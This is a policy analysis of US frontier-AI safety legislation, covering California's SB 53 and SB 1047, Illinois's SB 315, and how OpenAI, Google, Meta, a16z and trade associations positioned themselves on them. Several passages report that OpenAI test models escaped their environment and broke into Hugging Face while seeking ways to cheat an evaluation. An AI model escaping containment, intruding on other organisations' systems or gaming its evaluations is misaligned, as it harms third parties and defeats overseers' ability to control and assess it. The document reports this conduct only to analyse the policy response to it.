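The calculation assumes that each different law needs its own programme, which isn't always true. For example, a company can meet all three states' usual deadlines for incident reports by reporting within 72 hours everywhere. When laws differ only in strictness, the strictest state effectively sets the rule for the whole country, and the company pays for one programme. A company needs separate programmes only when states require different documents, use different definitions or contradict each other.

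A frontier developer therefore has a strong interest in what the law requires, as well as in its being the same in every state. This helps to explain the tone of *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 15 July 2026). Lehane listed the core requirements that states should share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned of "policy creep" beyond that core and wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

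The three laws cover the same main topics but differ in the details, which account for most of the compliance costs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found four measures, among them a safety framework, that recur across American and international rules. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for lawyers who have to apply these statutes, described "an emerging patchwork".

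The second half of the plan is for Congress to copy the states. Lehane argued in July that Congress could agree on a national law more easily if the law used provisions that large states had already enacted. Companies that already comply with those provisions would lose little, and members of Congress from those states could support a text their own legislatures had approved. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, also hoped for this effect, saying in a remark quoted by the law firm Akerman that such state laws make it "more likely for the federal government to pass something".

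Lehane's own precedent suggests that similar state laws can make a federal law less likely. He told Politico that he had modelled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states, but Congress never passed a privacy law. Once companies have most of the uniformity they want from the states, they have less reason to press Congress for a statute, and legislators feel less urgency. Privacy advocates also regarded many of those state laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because the laws stopped people from suing. Lehane answered that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, and Illinois was the first real test of that claim.

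### Why OpenAI supported the Illinois bill

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that contained a safe harbour from liability. The following month Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI disowned the safe harbour in written testimony to the Illinois Senate. In the testimony, which *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces from a report by Transformer, she wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 3444 partly because it "helped establish a pathway toward harmonization with emerging national standards". By then OpenAI had also endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill.

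OpenAI thus used harmonization as a reason to support two very different bills within weeks. Harmonization can justify any common text, strong or weak, so it can't explain why OpenAI accepted an annual audit that neither California nor New York required. A company that cared only about matching laws would have asked Illinois to drop the audit. Calvin expected OpenAI to do that, and told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. He had found OpenAI's earlier state lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard", and thought its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset.

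After the signing, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's reasons in a Daily Herald opinion article, *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. She wrote that with an audit, the state would not have to rely on companies "simply asserting" that they had complied. She also welcomed the annual reports that state officials must produce from 2029, with aggregated information on incidents and any recommended changes to the law. Lehane gave a more political reason, telling Politico that a role for government "gives confidence to the public about the nature of this technology", at a time when public opposition to AI was growing.

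OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement before the final vote, even though audits would cost it money, so the endorsement is better evidence of conviction than the company's late support for SB 53. The cost is limited, however, because the audit covers only compliance.

### The June 2026 blueprint

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for a national law based on the state laws, a stronger CAISI, and measures to help society withstand attacks and accidents.

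The national law would require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections, annual compliance audits and security for unreleased model weights. Developers would also have to track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. Once these requirements were in place, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep their role in areas such as youth protection, energy and education.

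CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once it had the staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Outside organisations certified by CAISI would also assess the largest developers periodically, including their internal use of highly capable models.

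This is a considerable change from the 2025 letter, in which Lehane offered a voluntary agreement with CAISI as a substitute for state duties. The blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI a legal duty.

The resilience measures include tighter export controls on advanced chips, more investment in biological and cyber defence, and a ban on federal agencies using unevaluated frontier systems. OpenAI also asked for "legal certainty" for developers that share safety information with one another.

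The most detailed response came from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined what each provision of the blueprint would need to work. She found that many of the duties depend on things that don't exist yet, such as an agreed method for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and a substantial pool of people qualified to audit a frontier developer. OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all rely on the term. Khan compared the problem with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident.

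Her main conclusion is that the blueprint specifies preemption "far more fully" than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments. Congress could therefore preempt the state laws quickly and then spend years building their replacement, with no working rules in the meantime.

This is a little unfair as a description of the drafting. OpenAI gave preemption a single sentence, and Khan herself warns that courts will have to decide what "the same frontier safety risks" means unless Congress defines it. The imbalance is in timing, because preemption works as soon as it becomes law, while a way to measure self-improvement would still have to be developed.

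OpenAI did make preemption conditional on the federal framework being in place, but that could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI is able to do its job. Khan's gap arises if it means only that the law has passed. Congress could prevent the gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could carry out the evaluations, but OpenAI didn't propose this.

Khan also worried about who would design the measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with frontier developers, using data the developers supply. Whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement largely decides which models count as dangerous, so companies could shape the law's effect without changing its text. She accepted that CAISI needs their expertise, and recommended that it publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say. She also asked why OpenAI wanted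 a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess that many, and the companies wouldn't be paying them. She acknowledged that this becomes harder as each company releases more models.

She had another concern about the request for legal certainty. Existing protections for sharing information about cyberattacks cover narrow technical data, such as signs that an attacker has broken in. Competitors who can also discuss evaluation methods and lessons relevant to releases could end up coordinating how they compete. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces another reader's comment that it was unclear what should happen if an evaluation found a model too dangerous to deploy.

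Khan was less critical of the blueprint's transparency requirements, which she considered close to ready to enact because companies already publish transparency reports and SB 53 provides a model. She thought Congress could pass the parts of the blueprint that resemble state law fairly soon, but that the parts that go beyond it would take years.

### The requests of August and September 2026

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed its models' role, although SB 53 did not require a report because the loss of control had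 injured nobody.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model bypassing another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. According to The Next Web, no other major AI company had asked for changes to SB 53, and it was unclear whether OpenAI could get them passed in the last days of the legislative session.

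These duties would be expensive. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Critics replied that smaller rivals would find such costs harder to bear.

On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory, "capability-based" regulation before it adjourned. The June blueprint had already proposed mandatory rules, but the September statement was more urgent and went further on several points. Lehane wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and a duty to notify any organisation whose protected systems a model had broken into during development. He expected to support serious bills "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". In July he had warned states against adding provisions, but now he wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements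 in place".

The same post endorsed four California bills:

- **SB 813** creates a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- **AB 1405** sets registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors.
- **SB 1119** requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.
- **AB 1864** requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or the equipment for making it, to follow federal screening standards.

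Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but did not say which. Of the four, only SB 1119 places its main duties on companies that offer chatbots. The others mostly regulate assessors, auditors and DNA suppliers, so OpenAI could support them while taking on comparatively few duties itself.

OpenAI's support also came late, after all four bills had passed the legislature. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, or the day before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI had backed the chatbot bill somewhat earlier, in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August (OpenAI, *Senate Bill 1119*, 2026).

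SB 813 is also hard to reconcile with Lehane's July view that states should stay out of highly technical reviews. He wrote that he still preferred the federal government to require such assessments, but that California could help set the rules until Congress acted.

### Why the position changed

Lehane attributed the new endorsements to "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". He cited Astra, a new model that OpenAI believed might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and research in which AI agents completed tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Other possible explanations include the Hugging Face intrusion, official investigations and public hostility to AI. The dates of these events help to distinguish some of the explanations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the intrusion and its discovery.

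| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces its Mythos model |
| May | OpenAI supports SB 315, including annual audits |
| 2 June | OpenAI proposes mandatory federal evaluations before release |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 15 July | Lehane warns states against "policy creep" |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| August | OpenAI warns of Astra's cyber capabilities |
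| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 to models in training |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls on Congress to act and endorses four California bills |

The intrusion can't have caused the whole change, because OpenAI had accepted audits and proposed mandatory evaluations before it happened. Those steps fit better with the shift in Washington that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it says, the debate changed remarkably, and officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI began to take them seriously. OpenAI may have been responding to what the new models could do, the change in political mood, or both.

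OpenAI's August request differed from its earlier proposals. In June it had proposed incident reports for "deployed models", which would not have covered an attack by models under test. On 15 July, five days before the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers, Lehane was still asking states to keep to a short common list. Five weeks later OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor models before release for break-ins at other organisations, like the one its agents had just carried out at Hugging Face. This match in content is better evidence than the timing alone that the intrusion shaped the request.

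Even so, the intrusion doesn't refute Lehane's explanation, because it also demonstrated what the models could do. OpenAI also warned about Astra between the discovery and the request. The timing can't show how much of OpenAI's concern came from the models' abilities and how much from embarrassment at losing control of them.

Investigations are a weaker explanation for the August request. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry in September, the same week as the call for national rules. According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had started a separate inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion. That inquiry became public only at the end of September, but OpenAI may have known about it long before then, so the dates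 don't show whether investigations influenced the request.

Other pressure was more visible. On 3 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI made its request, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing companies to disclose such attacks. Around the time OpenAI unveiled Astra, lawmakers behind all three state laws wrote in a letter that the agents' behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all", according to a press release from the California State Senate. The letter came after the August request but may have influenced the September one. Lehane was concerned about public opinion as early as May, so it may explain the general direction of OpenAI's policy but not the sudden change in August. Reuters noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company reason to reassure investors that it has its models under control.

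### Google and Microsoft

Google also wants national standards for frontier models, but it would have a different kind of body run them. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO, which would guide how developers identify and reduce risks, and verify their security practices and incident plans before they release frontier models. Google describes this as a middle way between "over-regulation and no regulation".

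On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, describe FARO as an independent, industry-based body that a federal agency would oversee (Frazier and Walker, 2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body that polices American brokerage firms under federal supervision. Existing laws would continue to govern less capable AI systems in wide use.

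OpenAI, by contrast, wants a government centre to evaluate the most capable models. An industry-based body could probably hire experts faster and pay them better than CAISI can. But it would also make Khan's worry about industry-written benchmarks more serious, because the industry would have a formal role in the institution that sets the standards. FINRA can fine and expel its members. If FARO had similar powers, it could penalise its members, whereas under OpenAI's proposal CAISI could only recommend changes.

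Google wants to start with a national institution, while OpenAI wants to reach a national standard through state laws. Google took no recorded position on SB 53 or SB 315, so legislators can't tell from its support for FARO whether it would accept those laws in the meantime.

Microsoft's position on these laws is less clear. In a 2024 letter it opposed SB 1047, a demanding bill, but it has no recorded position on SB 53 or SB 315. It may accept these narrower laws, prefer to leave the argument to trade associations, or consider their duties too light to be worth opposing publicly.

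## The case against state safety laws: investors, trade groups and Meta

No frontier developer opposed SB 53 in its own name. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine trade associations and business groups as opponents. The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Los Angeles County Business Federation opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless amended. Outside the legislature, much of the case against such laws comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups.

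### Regulating use instead of development

The firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how developers build models. Perault (2025) argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that injuring someone with a hammer is a crime, but no law dictates how to make hammers. Congress likewise placed no duties on the internet's underlying technical protocols, while websites and their users could still be held responsible for breaking the law. He thinks rules about model training make models harder to build without changing whether a fraudster who uses one is guilty of fraud. He would rather give prosecutors money and technical training, and pass new laws only where evidence shows that existing ones leave a gap.

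This argument is persuasive for most everyday harms, because there is a culprit to prosecute and the law against fraud applies whatever tool they used. SB 53 doesn't address such cases anyway.

The argument is weaker for catastrophes. The threat of prison won't deter an attacker who expects to die, and few defendants could pay for the damage from a pandemic. SB 53 also covers some risks that involve no harmful user. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Laws against hacking may apply to a case like that, but they don't help outsiders learn of the danger beforehand.

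Perault's firm has since given some ground. In a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, it suggests that a federal technical office could test models for the ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, or to evade human control. That office would be examining models, not uses. The roadmap also proposes a national list of "AI model facts" that developers of the more powerful models would publish:

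- who built the model;
- when they released it, and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or licence.

SB 53 already requires nearly the same list from every frontier developer, except for the period the training data covers. The disagreement is over incident reports, safety frameworks and risk assessments. Part of a16z's objection to broad disclosure rules is constitutional. The firm warns that courts may reject a mandate to publish information that is controversial, unduly burdensome or not purely factual. This warning has more force against risk assessments than against facts such as release dates, because whether a model could help to kill 50 people is partly a matter of judgement.

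### Costs for small companies

Perault also argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while startups can't. On a Lawfare podcast, he gave the example of impact assessments, in which a company has to foresee misuse of its product long after release. Such a fixed cost takes up a bigger share of a small company's budget. If only the largest developers can afford to comply, the law shields them from competition and consumers have fewer models to choose from.

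The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, used this argument against the audits in Illinois's SB 315. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called them an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, Capitol News Illinois reported. But the audit duty applies only to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so it does not cover the startups Kudon described.

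The same goes for SB 53's heavier duties, and even its lighter ones apply only above a computing threshold that is expensive to reach. Supporters of the bill told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 that companies training such models spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A young company could raise that much before it has much revenue, and would then have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents. Those duties are a real burden, but a small one compared with the cost of the training run.

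Other opponents complained that SB 53 regulated small developers too lightly. In their joint letter of September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They quoted Newsom's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size because small entities, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models.

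This is a good argument about risk, but it conflicts with Kudon's. If California had dropped the revenue threshold and changed nothing else, the full set of duties would have applied to the kind of young companies a16z wants to protect. The Chamber of Progress objected in a single letter that the bill would burden startups and that it might miss dangerous smaller models. The group proposed a threshold based on what a model can do and how people use it. That would fit the risk better, but somebody would have to pay to test many small models to find out which ones it covered.

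### How an investor sees the same bill

A venture fund owns parts of many young companies, expects most to fail, and depends on a few very large successes. Suppose a fund owns 10 per cent of each of 50 startups, and each startup has a 2 per cent chance of being worth $10 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. On average one startup succeeds, so the fund's holdings have an expected value of $1 billion. If a new rule cuts each startup's chance to 1.5 per cent, that expected value falls by $250 million, even if no startup pays a fine.

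The fund has reason to oppose a rule that exempts its companies today if it expects the rule to make them less likely to grow. A large developer's incentives are different because it has already succeeded, pays its own compliance costs, and may gain if fewer challengers reach its size.

SB 53 would probably have little of this effect, since a startup that reaches $500 million in revenue can afford to write a safety framework. Liability rules could have more. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* warns that if courts routinely held developers responsible for misuse by others, only companies "with the deepest pockets" might be left to build models. An investor who reasons this way should fight liability bills much harder than disclosure bills.

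Investors also have a different interest in safety from developers. According to a16z, its funds last 10 to 20 years, and a boom in unsafe or misleading products that ended in a bust would be bad for the firm. An accident at one company could turn the public against all the others, so a long-term investor has some reason to want precautions. But an investor can do well even if most of its companies fail, while a developer can't spread the risk of its own accident across other companies.

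### Models that nobody can recall

A company that hosts a model runs it on its own computers and can watch for misuse, fix faults and cut off customers. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. The developer can't recall the weights after publishing them.

Rules written with hosted models in mind can therefore be impossible to follow. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told legislators that a developer can't report incidents in systems it doesn't control. In September they still wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies its model. A coalition letter on SB 1047 published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) had gone further, saying that bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the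 frontier.

The objection is very strong against a duty to shut down every copy of a model, or liability for what strangers do with it, but SB 53 contains neither. An interim draft required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and exempted models outside their control. SB 53's duty to describe security practices covers only unreleased weights. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that never learns of an incident misses no deadline.

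Most of the work SB 53 requires can be done before release, while the developer still has control. That work matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. But the associations were right to ask who is responsible for a heavily altered copy. The September draft did not settle this clearly, and a company deciding whether to publish weights would want to know.

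### One market, many legislatures

Opponents make two complaints about state laws that are easy to confuse. They say that fifty legislatures will write incompatible laws, and that no single state should set rules for the whole country.

a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* counts more than 1,000 AI bills introduced by states in one year, many of which would impose heavy paperwork on model developers. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) warned Governor Newsom that a "state patchwork of model-level regulation" would slow the spread of useful models. But the count covers bills introduced, not laws passed, and most AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The association asked Newsom to veto five California bills, of which only SB 53 was aimed at frontier models. The other four concerned automated decisions, labels for AI-generated content, employee-management software, and AI in healthcare.

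The three state laws on frontier models are similar enough that Crowell & Moring call them "essentially a national framework". Kudon's testimony in Illinois partly supports this. He complained that the audit requirement broke a principle "we set out at the very beginning", which was that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) also reports his objection that no other state's law had such a provision. He seems to have minded the departure from the common framework more than the existence of state laws. His concern was reasonable, because each state that adds a requirement makes it easier for the next to add another.

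The second complaint is that if California's rule shapes how a developer releases a model everywhere, people in Ohio live under a rule made by legislators they can't vote out. This objection would apply even if no state laws conflicted. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* adds that models affect national security and foreign relations, which are federal responsibilities. The firm would leave regulating models to Congress and let states police harmful conduct within their borders, for example through consumer protection and civil rights law.

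Newsom, like Anthropic, answered that Congress hadn't acted. He called SB 53 a blueprint "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Many Republicans also defend the states' role. According to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican against curbing state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also insisted on his state's right to legislate. These points make state law a defensible stopgap, though they don't make California a good place to write national policy. The opponents' case will be much stronger once there is a federal law.

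### The race with China

Perault told Marketplace (*The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI*, 2025) that rules on model development "literally slow the process of developing models" and so give Chinese products an advantage. In its recommendations for the federal AI action plan, a16z cited DeepSeek's R1 model as a warning that other nations could catch up if American policy neglected competitiveness.

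DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the three state laws existed, so its gains on American companies are not evidence that safety laws hold developers back. They do suggest that the American lead is small. The strongest form of the argument is therefore that even a short delay could matter when the lead is a matter of months.

SB 53 should cause very little delay, because a developer needs nobody's permission to release a model and can publish its transparency report on the same day. More demanding safeguards can cause more. OpenAI said that the ones it adopted after the Hugging Face intrusion had delayed its research. The China argument is therefore more persuasive against the stronger rules that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026 than against SB 53, which a16z's allies were fighting in 2025.

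### What the letters on SB 53 asked for

The table compares the main requests that opponents of SB 53 made in July with the bill as it stood in September. The requests come from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups, and the comparison draws on the July and September analyses of the bill.

| Request in July 2025 | Bill in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Less detail in the published safety protocol | Developers describe how they "approach" each matter |
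| No power for the Attorney General to redefine which companies the law covers | A state department only makes recommendations to the legislature |
| Existing model cards to serve as transparency reports | Accepted |
| Penalties for false statements only where the developer meant to mislead, or was reckless | Partly accepted: statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt |
| Contractors not to count as "employees" in the whistleblower rules | Contractors lost the protection entirely |
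| Coverage based on risk, not developer size | Rejected; the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million |
| 60 days to correct a violation | Rejected |
| Redaction of any confidential information | Rejected |

Legislators went further than the groups had asked by excluding contractors. The July letter had suggested a new category of "covered person" that would still include them. The exclusion matters because outside testers and auditors are often contractors, and they may be the first to see a dangerous result.

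The three associations that signed the September letter acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but kept their formal position. Among other things, they still objected that hackers or foreign governments could obtain the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error. The bill partly addressed both concerns by exempting the summaries from public records requests and scaling fines to severity, though it doesn't guarantee that the state will keep the summaries secure.

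Some opponents of SB 53 objected to provisions that were later removed or had never been in the bill. The Consumer Technology Association's letter of 12 August focused on third-party audits, which a committee had added in July. Legislators removed the audits in September, but the association remained on the list of opponents, perhaps because it hadn't had time to respond. The Chamber of Progress criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not SB 53.

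### How a trade association reaches a position

A trade association has to write one letter for members who want different things. For example, an association might have three members. The first sells access to a hosted model and already publishes a safety framework, so it would have to change little to comply with SB 53. The second releases open weights and wants no responsibility for what others do with them. The third builds products on other companies' models and wants the original developer to bear as much of the responsibility as possible. The second and third disagree about who should be responsible for a modified model, and the first may not mind the bill at all. But all three would like 60 days to correct a mistake, smaller fines and stronger protection for trade secrets.

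A trade association's letter about a bill will tend to focus on views its members share. It will also tend to be negative, because a member that mildly favours the bill has little reason to use its influence to block the objections of a member that strongly dislikes it. An association can therefore oppose a bill that several of its members could accept.

The July letter contains some evidence of such differences. In one heading, the associations urge legislators to take "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" seriously, to avoid giving some companies a competitive advantage. The points below the heading include how to divide responsibility between a model's original developer and companies that later modify the model. The associations did not say which companies disagreed, or about what.

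An association also lets its members avoid opposing a bill publicly. A company that opposes a safety bill in its own name may have to explain itself to customers, employees and journalists. If its association opposes the bill instead, the company gets much of the benefit and can decline to comment. Nine groups and no developers are on record as opposing SB 53. Some developers may have left the opposition to their associations, or the developers may have been indifferent; the record is consistent with both.

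The committee's lists name the associations but not their member companies. The best clue is the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), in which a coalition opposed to SB 1047 wrote that "many of our members" had signed the White House commitments on AI. Only a small group of AI companies signed those, so the coalition's members evidently included several of them. The alert doesn't show which of them asked for the opposition, and membership may have changed before the SB 53 letters.

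It is just as hard to establish whether a member has publicly dissented from its trade association. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while nine associations opposed it, but that was dissent by a member only if Anthropic belonged to one of them at the time. Legislators have to ask developers directly for their positions.

### Meta's position

Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and took no registered position on SB 53 while the legislature was considering it. After Newsom signed it, a spokesperson said Meta "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Fortune (2025) identifies the spokesperson as Christopher Sgro.

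Meta made the statement after the bill had become law, too late to help it pass, so KQED overstates its significance by presenting it as a sign that other developers "got behind" the bill this time. Still, given the statement, Meta can't be listed as an opponent of SB 53. The statement does not define "balanced" or indicate whether Meta would accept an audit, a shorter reporting deadline or a larger fine.

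The law also required little that Meta hadn't already promised voluntarily, as the California State Senate noted in a press release. But in July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice.

Meta may have responded differently to the two California bills because it released its Llama models with open weights, which let outsiders adapt and build on them. It makes most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have imposed penalties for serious harm. Both are much harder to manage once copies are on other people's computers. SB 53 dropped those provisions, so Meta could have opposed the first bill and accepted the second without changing its views.

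That is an inference, since the statement on SB 53 didn't mention open weights. The inference also doesn't explain Meta's silence on SB 315, because a developer of open-weight models can prepare for a compliance audit about as easily as any other developer.

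## Audits, liability and the power to stop a model: where support ends

Most frontier developers now accept a duty to publish their safety procedures, or at least no longer fight it. They are much more divided over laws that let outsiders audit those procedures, make developers liable for a disaster, or allow a court or an official to stop a model. California tried to enact nearly all of these measures in SB 1047, and the arguments over that bill have returned in every later dispute.

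### SB 1047 and enforcement before harm

The California legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have banned the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

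SB 53 has no equivalent of that last rule. A developer may release a model it considers dangerous, as long as it follows its own framework and is honest about its assessment.

SB 1047 would also have required an annual compliance audit from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve certain state regulations before they took effect, according to the California Legislature.

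The shutdown requirement attracted the most criticism, especially because developers can't recall open-weight models. By August, legislators had limited the requirement to training runs and copies the developer controlled. The objection no longer applied to the bill, but opponents kept raising it.

The penalties were much larger than SB 53's, which have a maximum of $1 million. For a first violation, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million.

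On 23 July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if amended. It mainly objected that the July draft would have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought the science was too young for officials to know which precautions were adequate. It proposed that developers choose their own precautions and face liability if a catastrophe followed, with courts considering the quality of the safety protocol. It also wanted legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would have overseen developers.

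A well-known weakness of liability after the event is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth the cost. But a company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion in court, so the precaution saves it only $20 million in expected damages, and it will skip the precaution if it considers only its legal exposure.

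A state that enforces precautions in advance can correct this, but only if it knows which ones are worth $50 million. If it chooses badly, developers spend the money on the wrong tests and may have less left for the right ones. Anthropic's position in 2024 was reasonable if regulators didn't know enough yet, but it gets weaker as evaluation improves.

In mid-August, legislators accepted much of what Anthropic wanted. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal duty of "reasonable care". The audits and the shutdown requirement stayed, and the Attorney General could still ask a court for an order to stop a violation.

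Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain of this. The letter did not endorse the bill, and journalists who counted Anthropic among its supporters overstated the company's position. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, still quoted Anthropic's view that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden" in a letter urging California to enact it. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested but preferred its approach to OpenAI's, which they called fearmongering.

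OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in its letter that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "have national security implications best managed by the federal government". Lehane made much the same argument to Newsom a year later. No amendment could have resolved this, because OpenAI objected to any state law on the subject. It has since abandoned that objection in practice by endorsing the 2026 Illinois law, which also covers catastrophic risks.

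Meta and Google also opposed the bill, Meta mainly because of its open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill more publicly than any developer, argued that its thresholds were arbitrary and would burden startups. The $100 million cost threshold exempted nearly all startups at the time, so the firm's argument depended on indirect effects, such as larger companies no longer releasing models that startups build on.

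Elon Musk was the exception among owners of frontier developers. On 26 August he posted that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, citing his long support for regulating AI. His company, xAI, would have had to comply with it. But an owner's post is weaker evidence of a company's position than a formal letter, and xAI registered no position on SB 53.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a computing threshold and applies regardless of setting. The two bills differ most in what they require of companies above the threshold.

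| Provision | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million in company revenue |
| Safety document | Protocol written before training, with a redacted version published | Published framework |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | None beyond following the developer's own framework |
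| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | None |
| Outside check | Annual compliance audit from 2026 | Developer describes its approach to using outside assessors |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Large computing clusters | Operators check customers' identity | None |
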